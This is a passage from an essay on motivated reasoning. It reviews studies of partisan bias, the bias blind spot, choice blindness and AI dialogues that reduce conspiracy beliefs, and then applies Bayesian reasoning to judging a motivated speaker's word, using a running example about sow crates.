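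We can convert these correlations into the percentages used earlier for the dissonance experiments. If equal numbers of people read each version and ratings follow a bell curve, d = 2r / √(1 − r²), which gives about 0.48 for liberals and 0.53 for conservatives. A random liberal who read the welcome version would then rate it more favorably than a random liberal who read the unwelcome version about 63 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for conservatives. Knowing which party someone supports therefore barely helps predict how biased they are likely to be on a typical topic in these studies.

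Individual studies differed much more. In John Bullock's 2011 study of opinions on health care, with 1,633 participants, the correlation was 0.106 among liberals and 0.449 among conservatives. In a smaller 2013 study of several social policies by Jarret Crawford and colleagues, it was 0.536 among liberals, while conservatives showed no clear preference for their own side's version. Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true difference between the sides would usually fall between -0.175 and 0.175, depending on the study. They checked whether the topic, the type of sample and three other features explained the variation, and none clearly did. So one side may well be more biased on a particular topic, but showing this requires evidence about that topic.

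Published studies also showed more bias overall than unpublished ones (0.266 against 0.139), which suggests that the published record exaggerates how biased people are. The gap between liberals and conservatives was close to zero in both groups.

### What people say about findings they dislike

Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025), in *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, examined the complaints people make about unwelcome research. In five experiments, 7,040 American adults read short summaries of studies. Some summaries came in two versions that differed only in their conclusion. For example, in one version liberals were more intolerant than conservatives, and in the other conservatives were more intolerant than liberals.

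The first two experiments gave mixed results, and in the second, swapping which side came out as the intolerant one had almost no effect on how confusing people found the writing. In the later experiments, which had more participants, both liberals and conservatives found the summary less clear when their own side came out as the intolerant one. They also agreed more strongly that data could not answer such a question.

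For the final experiment, which had 2,020 participants, the researchers wrote pairs of contradictory complaints. The table shows how much more strongly, on a seven-point scale, people agreed with each complaint when the summary portrayed their own side as more intolerant.

| Complaint | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a few people is better than using numbers | 0.32 | 0.44 |
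| The study needed a much larger sample | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| The researchers are unintelligent | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| The researchers use their high intelligence to manipulate people | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| The finding is old news | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| The research is preposterous | 0.68 | 1.78 |

The experiment shows that offended readers agreed more with whichever complaint they saw, even when it concerned something identical in both versions of the summary, such as the sample size. It does not show that individual readers contradicted themselves. Each participant rated only one complaint from each pair about this summary, and rated the other about a summary on a different topic, so the people who called the finding old news were not the same people who called it preposterous.

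Conservatives reacted more strongly than liberals on most of the fourteen measures, with an average effect of 1.09 points against 0.46. This difference is hard to interpret as a reason to discount one side more, because the researchers calculated it from a straight line relating people's ideology to their reaction. The line places someone at the middle of the ideological scale halfway between the two sides, so that person would judge the summary about intolerant conservatives more harshly by (1.09 − 0.46) / 2, or about 0.3 points, despite belonging to neither side.

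One possible reason is that many readers, whatever their own politics, saw the claim about conservatives as partisan. That would raise the conservatives' figure by about 0.3 points and lower the liberals' by the same amount, and without it both would be about 0.78. Or conservatives may really have been more biased, and the straight line misrepresents people in the middle. We can't tell from the averages which is right. In the first experiment, which used a summary about open-mindedness, liberals took more offense when the other side came out ahead.

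### The dispute over whether the sides are equal

In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) reject the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argue, among other things, that the original researchers chose topics and materials for other purposes, and in ways that tended to hide differences between the sides. For example, someone who wants to demonstrate bias in general will naturally pick a topic on which both sides feel strongly, such as the death penalty.

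In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto and his co-authors argue that a fair comparison needs topics on which both sides have something to defend. Such topics don't guarantee equal bias, since Democrats might judge a policy by its contents while Republicans follow their party, or the reverse. The reply defends the experiments convincingly, but it leaves open whether one side more often faces facts that threaten its commitments in everyday politics.

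Baron and Jost also point to evidence that good reasoning habits are more common among liberals, such as earlier studies linking conservatism to dogmatism and a need for order. Arceneaux and colleagues, in *A critical evaluation and research agenda*, note that most of this evidence comes from surveys in which people describe their own personality and politics. Someone who admits to disliking ambiguity may still judge an unwelcome study fairly. PsyPost's *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* also describes a survey in which a disposition toward open-minded thinking was only moderately correlated with being liberal, so a person can have one without the other.

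The two teams also disagree about accuracy. Baron and Jost argue that discussing bias is incoherent without some standard of accuracy. Ditto and his co-authors answer that bias lies in how people reach their beliefs, which is separate from whether those beliefs are accurate. One side could have more accurate beliefs because its newspapers are better, even if both sides reason equally badly about what they read. Ditto's team also predicts that liberals would accept a weak study supporting climate change as readily as a strong one, which would be a bias toward a true belief.

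### Different starting beliefs

Even matched materials may not reveal a motive. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that when researchers change a study's conclusion, they change both how welcome it is and how well it fits what the reader already believes. That fit can affect the reader's judgment without any motive.

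For example, suppose Ben has read widely and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that crates cause lasting distress. He hears about a new study and, knowing little about its methods, gives it an even chance of being sound. Suppose sound studies reach the right answer 80 percent of the time and poor ones 50 percent of the time. Ben should then expect a sound study to report distress with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a poor one with probability 0.5. If the study reports distress, he should put the chance that it is sound at 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60 percent. If it reports no distress, that chance falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34 percent.

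Ben would think much better of the study that agreed with him, although the calculation doesn't depend on what he wants to be true. Someone who was 90 percent sure that crates are harmless would favor the other study. Similarly, Druckman and McGrath (2019) argue in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that the evidence fits two explanations equally well. People may reject unwelcome facts, or they may want to be accurate but trust different sources.

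Ditto and his co-authors anticipated this objection and left out experiments that measured only people's general opinions after reading new information. They accept that prior beliefs should influence what someone concludes from a study, but think that people should judge the study's quality mainly by its methods. Otherwise, no study could change anyone's mind. They also cite cases that prior beliefs explain poorly, such as an experiment in which people were more willing to accept an unclear mark on a ballot if it was a vote for their own candidate. In the example above, Ben relied on the result because he knew little about the methods. The more he learns about how the researchers chose and observed the sows, the less the result should affect his opinion of the study's quality.

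Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, took prior beliefs out of the comparison. He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on topics such as crime, climate change and gun laws. For each question, they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that never did, and they estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one. More accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a bonus.

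Suppose Ana takes part and guesses that 30 percent of crated sows develop sores, and she thinks the true figure is as likely to be above 30 as below it. A message saying the figure is "higher" or "lower" then gives her no information about whether the source is truthful. If she trusts "lower" more than "higher", her prior belief can't be the reason. Thaler's participants showed a similar bias on political questions, rating messages that suited their party an average of 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. He found the effect on eight of nine political topics. A second experiment a year later gave the same result.

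The gap was about 4 points for people who rated the two parties almost equally and about 14 points for those who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest. That difference is much larger than the one between liberals and conservatives in the meta-analysis, so the strength of people's commitment may predict their bias better than which side they are on.

Another way to separate methods from results is to hide the results. In Celniker and Ditto's *Of preferences and priors* (2024), some participants judged a study's quality before they knew what it had found, and others judged it afterwards. Across four studies with 4,010 people, those who knew the results judged the same research differently depending on their politics. Their preferences and prior beliefs each had a separate influence. Tappin and his colleagues were therefore right that prior beliefs can produce the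 pattern, but those beliefs don't seem to account for all of it. Celniker and Ditto suggest using the same method to compare liberals with conservatives, which would be a better test than most of the experiments in the meta-analysis.

### Education, numeracy and expertise

For years, many researchers argued that the best educated and most scientifically literate people are the most prone to motivated reasoning about contested science. The magazine article *The science literacy paradox* sums up this view.

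The best-known evidence came from Dan Kahan and colleagues, who gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. Some participants were told the numbers were about a skin cream, and others that they were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately. With the handgun table, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives disagreed most when they were highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people who can do the harder calculation do it only when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

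Later tests have not supported the idea that more sophisticated thinkers are more influenced by their political identity. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand found no evidence of this after accounting for people's prior factual beliefs, although more sophisticated thinkers did seem to rely more on those beliefs. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested a large, randomly recruited sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Thaler recorded his participants' education, income and religion, and found no sizable differences between demographic groups after accounting for party preference.

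Being educated or good with numbers doesn't seem to make people more biased, but there is no sign that it makes them less biased either. If Ben has a doctorate and Ana left school at sixteen, he may well know more about how to read a study, but that isn't a reason to think he reads unwelcome studies more fairly than Ana does.

It is unclear whether professional researchers do better. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analyzed an experiment in which 71 teams of researchers used the same data to study whether immigration affects public support for social programs. They reported that the researchers' own views on immigration had influenced their results. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, then found a coding error that had effectively removed 80 results from four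 teams, all of which went against this conclusion. When they corrected the error, the association between the researchers' views and their results was no longer statistically significant. Experts may still be biased, since a modest bias would be hard to detect with so few teams.

### The bias blind spot

Ditto and colleagues also asked 951 visitors to a psychology website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats and Republicans each thought the other side was much more biased than their own.

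The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues named this kind of pattern the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. In surveys they published in 2002, people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, their classmates or other travelers at an airport. In another experiment, students compared themselves with their peers on various qualities, and most rated themselves as better than average. The researchers then explained that people tend to overrate themselves in this way, and asked the students whether their ratings had been accurate. Of those who had rated themselves above average, about a quarter said they might have been too generous, most stood by their ratings, and some said they had been too modest.

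In later work, Pronin argued that we check ourselves for bias by examining our own thoughts, where we usually find only reasons. We can't see other people's thoughts, so we look at what they stand to gain. Looking inward will not reveal a bias that works outside awareness. A reader who sides with Ben may therefore notice Ana's dinner at once, find only sound arguments in their own thoughts, and conclude that only Ana is biased.

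Intelligence doesn't seem to help with this either. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several well-known reasoning errors to students and asked how likely they and other people were to make them. The students generally thought other people were more likely to, and those with higher cognitive ability showed this blind spot at least as much as the rest. When the researchers gave the students problems that tend to produce these errors, those without the blind spot were no better at avoiding them, so admitting that one might be biased is not much of a safeguard.

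The blind spot also doesn't show that suspicions about other people are wrong. Ana may be as biased as the reader thinks. The reader is more likely to be mistaken in assuming, without having checked, that she and her allies are less biased than Ana.

### Considering the opposite

One remedy is to imagine the opposite result. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment, telling some participants to be as objective as possible, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. These participants no longer rated the studies that agreed with them as better. The experiment was small by today's standards, but the result makes sense. People who already think they are being objective don't know what to change when told to be objective, and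 imagining the opposite result gives them something specific to do.

Suppose a reader who sides with Ben looks up a study Ana cited that followed 40 sows and found no lasting distress. Her first thought is that 40 is too few. She should ask whether she would have objected if the same 40 sows had shown severe distress. If not, she should drop the objection or apply it to the studies Ben cites too. She may still doubt the result if she has good independent evidence that crates cause distress, but then her reason is that evidence, not the number of sows. A reader who sides with Ana can ask the same question about Ben's studies.

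Hiding a study's result may work better than asking people to imagine a different one, which is hard once they know the real result. Celniker (2022) presents hiding results as a way to reduce bias as well as measure it, in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*. In the town, someone could copy out only the methods of the studies Ana and Ben rely on. People on both sides could then rate those methods before learning which studies had found distress.

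None of the experiments in this section compared people who eat pork with people who campaign against crates. The closest comparison, between liberals and conservatives, gives no reason to expect a large difference, and Thaler's results suggest that anyone with a strong commitment deserves some suspicion. Ben has a strong commitment, since he has campaigned for ten years. Ana's may be weaker if she just likes pork, or stronger if her family raises pigs. A reader would need to know more about Ana than which side she is on to justify discounting her word more than Ben's.

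## How to test whether a stated reason supports the belief

A stated reason supports a belief if the person would be less confident without it. Ana says the studies convinced her that crates cause no lasting distress, and they may have. But psychologists have found people giving sincere reasons for choices they never made. They have also found that people often become less sure of a belief when someone counters the reasons they gave for it, which would be surprising if stated reasons never mattered. Anyone who suspects Ana or Ben of rationalizing therefore has to check whether the stated reason supports the belief in that particular case.

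### Reasons for choices nobody made

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When someone asks us why we like a person or took a job, we name a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. On this account, whether our answer is correct depends on whether the real cause is obvious enough for us to think of it.

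Much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from dissonance experiments. In one, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to go through it again. They told some that the research was very important, and others that the experimenter was more or less just curious. Those given the weaker reason learned better the second time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if they had decided that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they didn't describe the shocks as significantly less painful than the other group did. Nisbett and Wilson found that in most of the comparable studies they could find, people's behavior or bodily reactions also changed while their descriptions of their feelings did not.

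In a 1970 induced-compliance experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, students who believed they had freely chosen to write an essay moved toward the position it argued. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students said they had held their new opinion all along, while the control group remembered their old opinions accurately.

This evidence has weaknesses. A small experiment that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. Nisbett and Wilson also wrote to the original researchers to ask whether people's words and behavior were correlated. Only three still had the data, and none of them had found a correlation, but three replies are a small basis for a general claim. Many of these experiments also concern causes that nobody would offer as a reason. A person might not realize that a feeble excuse had made the shocks more bearable, and still know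 which argument convinced her about taxes. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people's reports are sometimes correct, though they attributed this to good guesses about causes.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden used a magic trick to catch false explanations more directly. In one version, reported in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), they showed 40 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces, for four seconds each, and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Most people explained the choice without noticing the swap. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that in the team's first such experiment, in 2005, some people even mentioned features that only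 the substituted face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed with twelve statements. When participants turned the page, a slip came off and revealed altered versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them, including two altered ones. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before, and 69 percent missed at least one of the two reversals.

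In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered voters' survey answers during a Swedish election campaign. They changed answers on issues that divided the left from the right, so that the completed surveys put voters in the opposing camp. The table shows how often people noticed the changes in each experiment.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Noticed at the time | Noticed by the end |
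|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (2005) | The chosen photograph | 13% | 30% |
| Faces (2013) | The chosen photograph | 11% | 33% |
| Moral opinions (2012) | The direction of a statement | 41% | 47% |
| Political issues (2013) | The voter's answers | | 22% at most |

Some participants may have noticed a change and kept quiet out of politeness. Hall and his colleagues tried to prevent this by making answers easy to correct and by asking increasingly direct questions afterwards. It is also reasonable to trust a form you have just filled in, so people who accepted an altered answer may still have held a real opinion beforehand. In the moral survey, people were more likely to catch a reversal when they had expressed a stronger view, but they still missed almost a third of reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general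 were no better at catching reversals.

The effects on later choices are mixed. When Johansson and colleagues showed people the same faces again, they repeated their original choice 93 percent of the time if there had been no trick and 57 percent of the time if there had. Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice experiments mostly doesn't apply to this result, because the experimenter decided which face people thought they had chosen. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports an Argentine study in which altered answers did not change how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed anything wrong, so their original opinions must still have had some effect.

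*Depolarizing American voters* suggests that participants look at their survey answers and infer what their reasons must have been, as Bem's self-perception theory would predict. If so, a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence that the reason came before the opinion. But the trick makes people explain answers they never gave, so it can't show how often their explanations of real answers are wrong. Ana's case also differs from that of someone who looked at two faces for four seconds, because she has held her view for years.

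### What happens when someone answers the reasons

Other experiments used a language model to argue with people about their own evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo restated each theory in a sentence, and participants rated how sure they were of it from 0 to 100. The model then tried to refute their evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about something else, such as cats and dogs.

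People who argued with the model lost about a fifth of their initial confidence in the belief. Their belief fell by 16.8 points more than the control group's in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27 percent of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The researchers asked the same people again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra program. Their belief did not fall, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

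In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. The researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern*). The corrected data from Costello and colleagues, released that September, cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still show a reduction of about 20 percent that lasts for two months, although the exact figures above come from the original analysis. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

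The model might have succeeded because people found it polite, neutral or impressive, rather than because of what it told them. To test this, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the dialogue at a time in *Just the Facts*. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
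| Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants rate their belief before describing their evidence | 10.3 |
| Participants rate a statement that leaves out their evidence | 13.3 |
| AI tries to persuade without evidence or argument | 3.8 |

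Removing the evidence and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the model's messages were mostly stories, analogies and emotional appeals. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so tone or length may still matter a little. In a second experiment with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79 percent of the effect of a full dialogue, which suggests the back-and-forth is mostly unnecessary.

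One version asked participants to rate a statement that described only the conspiracy and left out their evidence for it. If people had conceded that a particular document was fake while remaining just as sure of the conspiracy, belief should have fallen less in this version, but it fell at least as much.

Other follow-ups had broadly similar results. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a 2025 experiment with 955 people, in which the arguments worked about equally well when participants thought they came from a human expert. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Dialogues tailored to their values worked about as well as those focused on information, but the AI checked facts in both versions, so this doesn't show that appeals to values are enough. *Dialogues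 with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people gave up particular false beliefs but didn't get better in the long term at telling true claims from false ones.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), however, tested the method just after two major events, including the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Belief still fell, even though the AI did not yet have much evidence to cite. Pointing out that nobody has good evidence for the theory either may be enough to reduce belief.

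These experiments make it hard to argue that people who believe something for psychological comfort will ignore all evidence against it. It is less clear whether the reasons people listed had sustained the belief. *Just the Facts* didn't include a version that gave people strong evidence without addressing their listed reasons, so we don't know how much addressing those reasons contributed. Evidence clearly mattered to participants, but most stayed on the believing side of the scale, so other things may have mattered too.

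### Answering Ana's reason

The same approach also works for a single person. If a reason supports a belief, a good objection to that reason should make the person less confident in the belief. Suppose Ana relies mainly on the study of 40 sows. Ben points out that the researchers measured only weight and litter size, and argues that a distressed sow can gain weight normally. If Ana becomes less sure about crates, the study was probably supporting her belief.

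If she doesn't accept the criticism of the study, she may have a good reply, such as another study in which distressed sows did lose weight. The tester should therefore ask whether she accepts the criticism before drawing any conclusion from her confidence. Her confidence suggests that the study isn't her real reason only if she accepts that it provides no evidence about distress and is still just as sure as before.

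Ben should take the test too. He says he saw sows biting the bars of their crates for long periods. A vet might tell him that he visited just before feeding time, and that sows in the same farm's open pens were chewing just as much. If he accepts this and his confidence doesn't change at all, his visit was probably not what convinced him.

A change in belief can also be misleading. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue for or against it. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it. More than a quarter of the checkable claims it made in favor of the theories were false. After a second conversation corrected the false claims,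 belief fell slightly below its starting level.

So Ana may respond to reasons and still end up further from the truth, if Ben's criticism is wrong or he invented his figures. She may also agree on the spot just to be polite. Asking her again a few weeks later, when Ben isn't in the room, would help to rule that out.

### When the belief survives

A belief may have several supports, so losing one should sometimes weaken it very little. Opponents who lose an argument and keep the belief are therefore not necessarily rationalizing, though people often treat this as proof that they are.

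Suppose Ana was undecided about whether crates cause lasting distress, then read three independent studies that found they don't. Each study tripled the odds that they don't, so the odds are now 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, and she should be about 96 percent confident. If Ben completely discredits one study, the odds fall to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. With two discredited she should be 75 percent confident, and with all three discredited she is back at 50 percent. Losing the first study should lower her confidence by only 6 points and losing the third by 25, although the studies are equally strong. If Ben gives up after discrediting the first, he will probably conclude that she ignores evidence, even though she responded to it correctly.

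It would be more suspicious if Ana produced a new reason every time an old one failed and her confidence never changed. Even then, she might have had all the reasons from the start and mentioned the strongest one first. We can reduce this uncertainty by asking her, before the argument starts, to list everything that supports her view and roughly how much each item matters. If Ben then rebuts every item to her satisfaction and she is still 96 percent sure, the list left out something important.

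That missing support could be her wish to go on eating pork, or it could be knowledge she can't put into words. She might have grown up around pigs and have a good sense of when one is unwell. Keith Lehrer's lawyer, who trusted the fortune-telling cards, would also keep believing in his client's innocence if someone refuted his legal reasoning. The test can show that a belief doesn't depend on the stated reason, but finding out what it does depend on takes further questions.

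### Changing the motive but not the evidence

Eating an animal gives a person a motive to think it can't suffer much, but no evidence about its mind. If people's beliefs about the animal's mind change when only their motive changes, the motive must have some influence on those beliefs.

In a 2010 study, Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave meat-eaters either dried beef or nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef expressed less moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. The researchers found only an indirect effect on beliefs about the cow's capacity to suffer, through a statistical link with the moral status participants gave it.

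Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues reported a closer test in 2012. Meat-eaters wrote about how an animal becomes meat, expecting to taste either meat or fruit afterwards. They also rated the mental capacities of a cow or a sheep. Those expecting meat gave the animal lower ratings than those expecting fruit, although both groups had the same information about it. The researchers also reported that denying the animal a mind was associated with less unpleasant feeling, as dissonance theory predicts.

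Both experiments were small, with little more than a hundred participants each, and the upcoming meal may have affected more than participants' motives. People who are about to eat beef may think of a cow as food, which brings different features of it to mind. A 2011 study by Boyka Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian supports this possibility. Participants read about a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea, and those told that local people eat it thought it less able to suffer. They presumably had no plans to eat tree kangaroo themselves, so an upcoming meal can't explain the result.

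An average difference between groups also doesn't show what any one person would have believed with a different motive. But someone could ask Ana to judge the same evidence about an animal she doesn't want to eat. Suppose a dog breeder kept his dogs in stalls too narrow to turn around in, and the dogs had the same rise in stress hormones and chewed the bars for as many hours as the sows do. If Ana would call this lasting distress in dogs but not in sows, she should be able to say why. She may have a good answer, because the species differ and the same hormone level can mean different things in each. If she has no answer, or finds one only after a long search, her motive becomes a more likely explanation.

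Ben needs a case in which his motive would favor the opposite conclusion. Some outdoor farms put rings in sows' noses to stop them from digging up the fields. If his campaign recommends such farms, someone could ask him whether the same hormone readings would count as signs of distress there. He might reply that a ringed sow can still walk around. That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain why he should trust the measurement on one farm and not on another.

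Sometimes a change in circumstances alters a person's motive for a belief, and we can see whether the belief changes too. Suppose Ana's doctor tells her to give up pork, and over the next few months she comes to think that keeping pigs in crates is cruel, without having read anything new. Eating pork was probably influencing her earlier view. If her view stays the same, we learn less, since she may have formed it years ago because of what she ate and kept it out of habit.

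### Which came first

A reason that someone first came across after settling on a belief can't explain why they adopted it. In principle, we can check this by finding out whether the reason or the commitment came first. Suppose Ana wrote on the town's website four years ago that crates must be fine, since farmers wouldn't use them otherwise. She read the studies only this spring, when the proposed ban came up, so they can't have led her to the belief.

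Ben's case could look similar. Perhaps he joined the campaign ten years ago after seeing a photograph of a crated sow, and the studies he now cites came out four years later. If so, he did not join because of those studies, even if he now says he did.

The dates should come from letters, posts or leaflets wherever possible. Asking people what they used to think is risky, because the students in Bem and McConnell's experiment confidently misremembered opinions they had held only a week before. Ana may sincerely remember reading the studies first even if she didn't. Records can mislead too, since people often have a reason long before anyone asks them to write it down.

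We also need to compare the timing of the reason with that of the right commitment. Ana has probably eaten pork since she was a small child, so any reason she gives about pigs came later. The same is true of nearly everyone who grew up eating meat, including those who have thought about it carefully. It is more informative to ask when she made up her mind about crates.

Even when a reason clearly came second, it may be what supports the belief now. Ben may have joined because of a photograph and stayed because of the studies, and he might have quit if the studies had shown no distress. To find out, we would have to use the earlier test and see whether rebutting the studies makes him less sure. The order is still useful to know, because people who look for support after making up their minds tend to stop when they find some. If Ana read the studies only after committing herself publicly, her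 neighbors have more reason to ask how she found them and whether she came across any with contrary results.

### Agreeing in advance on what would count

If Ana's belief depends on evidence, some evidence should be able to weaken it, and she can say what that is before anyone knows the result. Suppose a university is about to compare 200 sows in crates with 200 in open pens over a full breeding cycle. Ana might write down that she will support the ban if the crated sows still have clearly higher stress hormone levels after three months. Ben might write that he will stop calling the crates cruel if the study finds no difference between the two groups in hormones, injuries or behavior.

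People can easily leave themselves no way to be wrong. Ben may say that a crated sow is distressed if she bites the bars and has given up if she lies still. Either claim might be true, but if he would count both results in his favor, neither can support his view. Suppose he is 80 percent sure that crates cause distress and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the researchers will see a lot of bar-biting. If seeing it would raise his confidence to 86 percent, not seeing it must lower his confidence to 66 percent, because 0.7 × 86 + 0.3 × 66 = 80. If he thinks his confidence would rise either way, he should already be more than 80 percent sure. He could fix this by naming something that a contented sow would do and a distressed one wouldn't.

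When the results come out, Ana may object that stress hormones are a poor measure of distress. The written agreement lets others ask whether she could have objected earlier. She knew in advance that the researchers would measure hormones, so if she complains about them only after an unwelcome result, the result is probably what bothers her. An objection that a broken ventilator had overheated the crates halfway through the study would be different, since she couldn't have foreseen that. Asking people to commit beforehand works for the same reason as Celniker and Ditto's method of having people judge a study before they know its results.

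People's answers about what would change their minds are not very reliable predictions. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, someone who gives such an answer is partly guessing about how her own mind works. She may sincerely name a result and then not change her mind when she sees it. So it makes more sense to treat her answer as a commitment others can hold her to than as a forecast. A refusal to name anything is also ambiguous. Ana might refuse because no evidence could change her mind, or because she doesn't trust Ben to describe the result fairly. Someone who already has very strong evidence can reasonably say that no single study would change her mind, as long as she can describe a series of studies that would.

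Ana and Ben have to cooperate before anyone can answer their reasons properly or get them to commit to terms in advance. A neighbor can look up old posts and leaflets without asking them. With a stranger on television, it may be impossible to do any of this, so the suspicion of rationalization remains a guess.

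## How much to discount a reason once bias is suspected

Even when nobody can test whether Ana's reasons support her belief, her neighbors have to decide what to make of them. They would commit what philosophers call the genetic fallacy (after "genesis", not genes) if they decided whether her belief is true purely by how she came to hold it. For example, they might argue, "Ana denies that crates distress sows because she likes pork, so they must distress sows." This is a mistake because her taste for pork has no effect on how the sows feel.

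How someone came to a belief can affect how much weight their word deserves. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives an example in which he believes that Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause his belief and also justifies it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. So naming a belief's cause isn't enough to discredit it. But suppose White believed it only because he had been hoping for a boy. He would then have believed it whatever the baby's sex, so his word would give us no information about whether the baby was a boy, though the belief might still be true.

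### What a person's word is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which someone's word should move a listener. It is simplest in odds, where a 50 percent chance is 1 to 1 and a 75 percent chance is 3 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the claim is true before the person speaks, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the person would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that he would make it if it were false.

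Suppose a listener has no idea whether crates cause sows lasting distress, so she starts at 50 percent. A visitor with no stake in the question tells her that they do. If it were true, he would say this 60 percent of the time, and if it were false, 20 percent. He is therefore three times as likely to say it if it is true (60 / 20 = 3), so her odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent.

Suppose instead that she hears the same claim from a campaigner, who would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 75 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 90 / 75 = 1.2, so her confidence should rise only to about 55 percent. The campaigner is more likely than the visitor to report real distress, but his report is weaker evidence because he would probably have reported distress even if there were none.

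With a still stronger motive, he might make the claim 95 percent of the time whether or not it is true. The ratio would then be 1, and the listener would stay at 50 percent. Wanting a claim to be true can bring the ratio down toward 1, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to make the claim more often when it is false than when it is true. "He would say that" is therefore a reason to ignore someone's word, but not to believe the opposite.

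The exception is a speaker who is more likely to make a claim if it is false. Suppose a pork company has a 10 percent chance of publishing a statement that its sows are fine in a month when they are, and a 40 percent chance in a month when an inspector has found injuries. The ratio is 10 / 40 = 0.25, so a reader who thought it 50 percent likely that the sows were fine should lower that to 20 percent after seeing the statement. A habitual liar's statements can have the same effect. But a critic who wants to treat Ana's assurance this way needs evidence that she gives such assurances mainly when something is wrong.

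Listeners can also learn from what a motivated speaker doesn't claim. The campaigner would keep quiet about distress 10 percent of the time if it were real and 25 percent of the time if it were not. If he comes back from a farm and reports none, the ratio is 10 / 25 = 0.4, and the listener should lower the probability of real distress from 50 percent to about 29 percent. His usual claim would justify a much smaller change.

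### How strong the motive is

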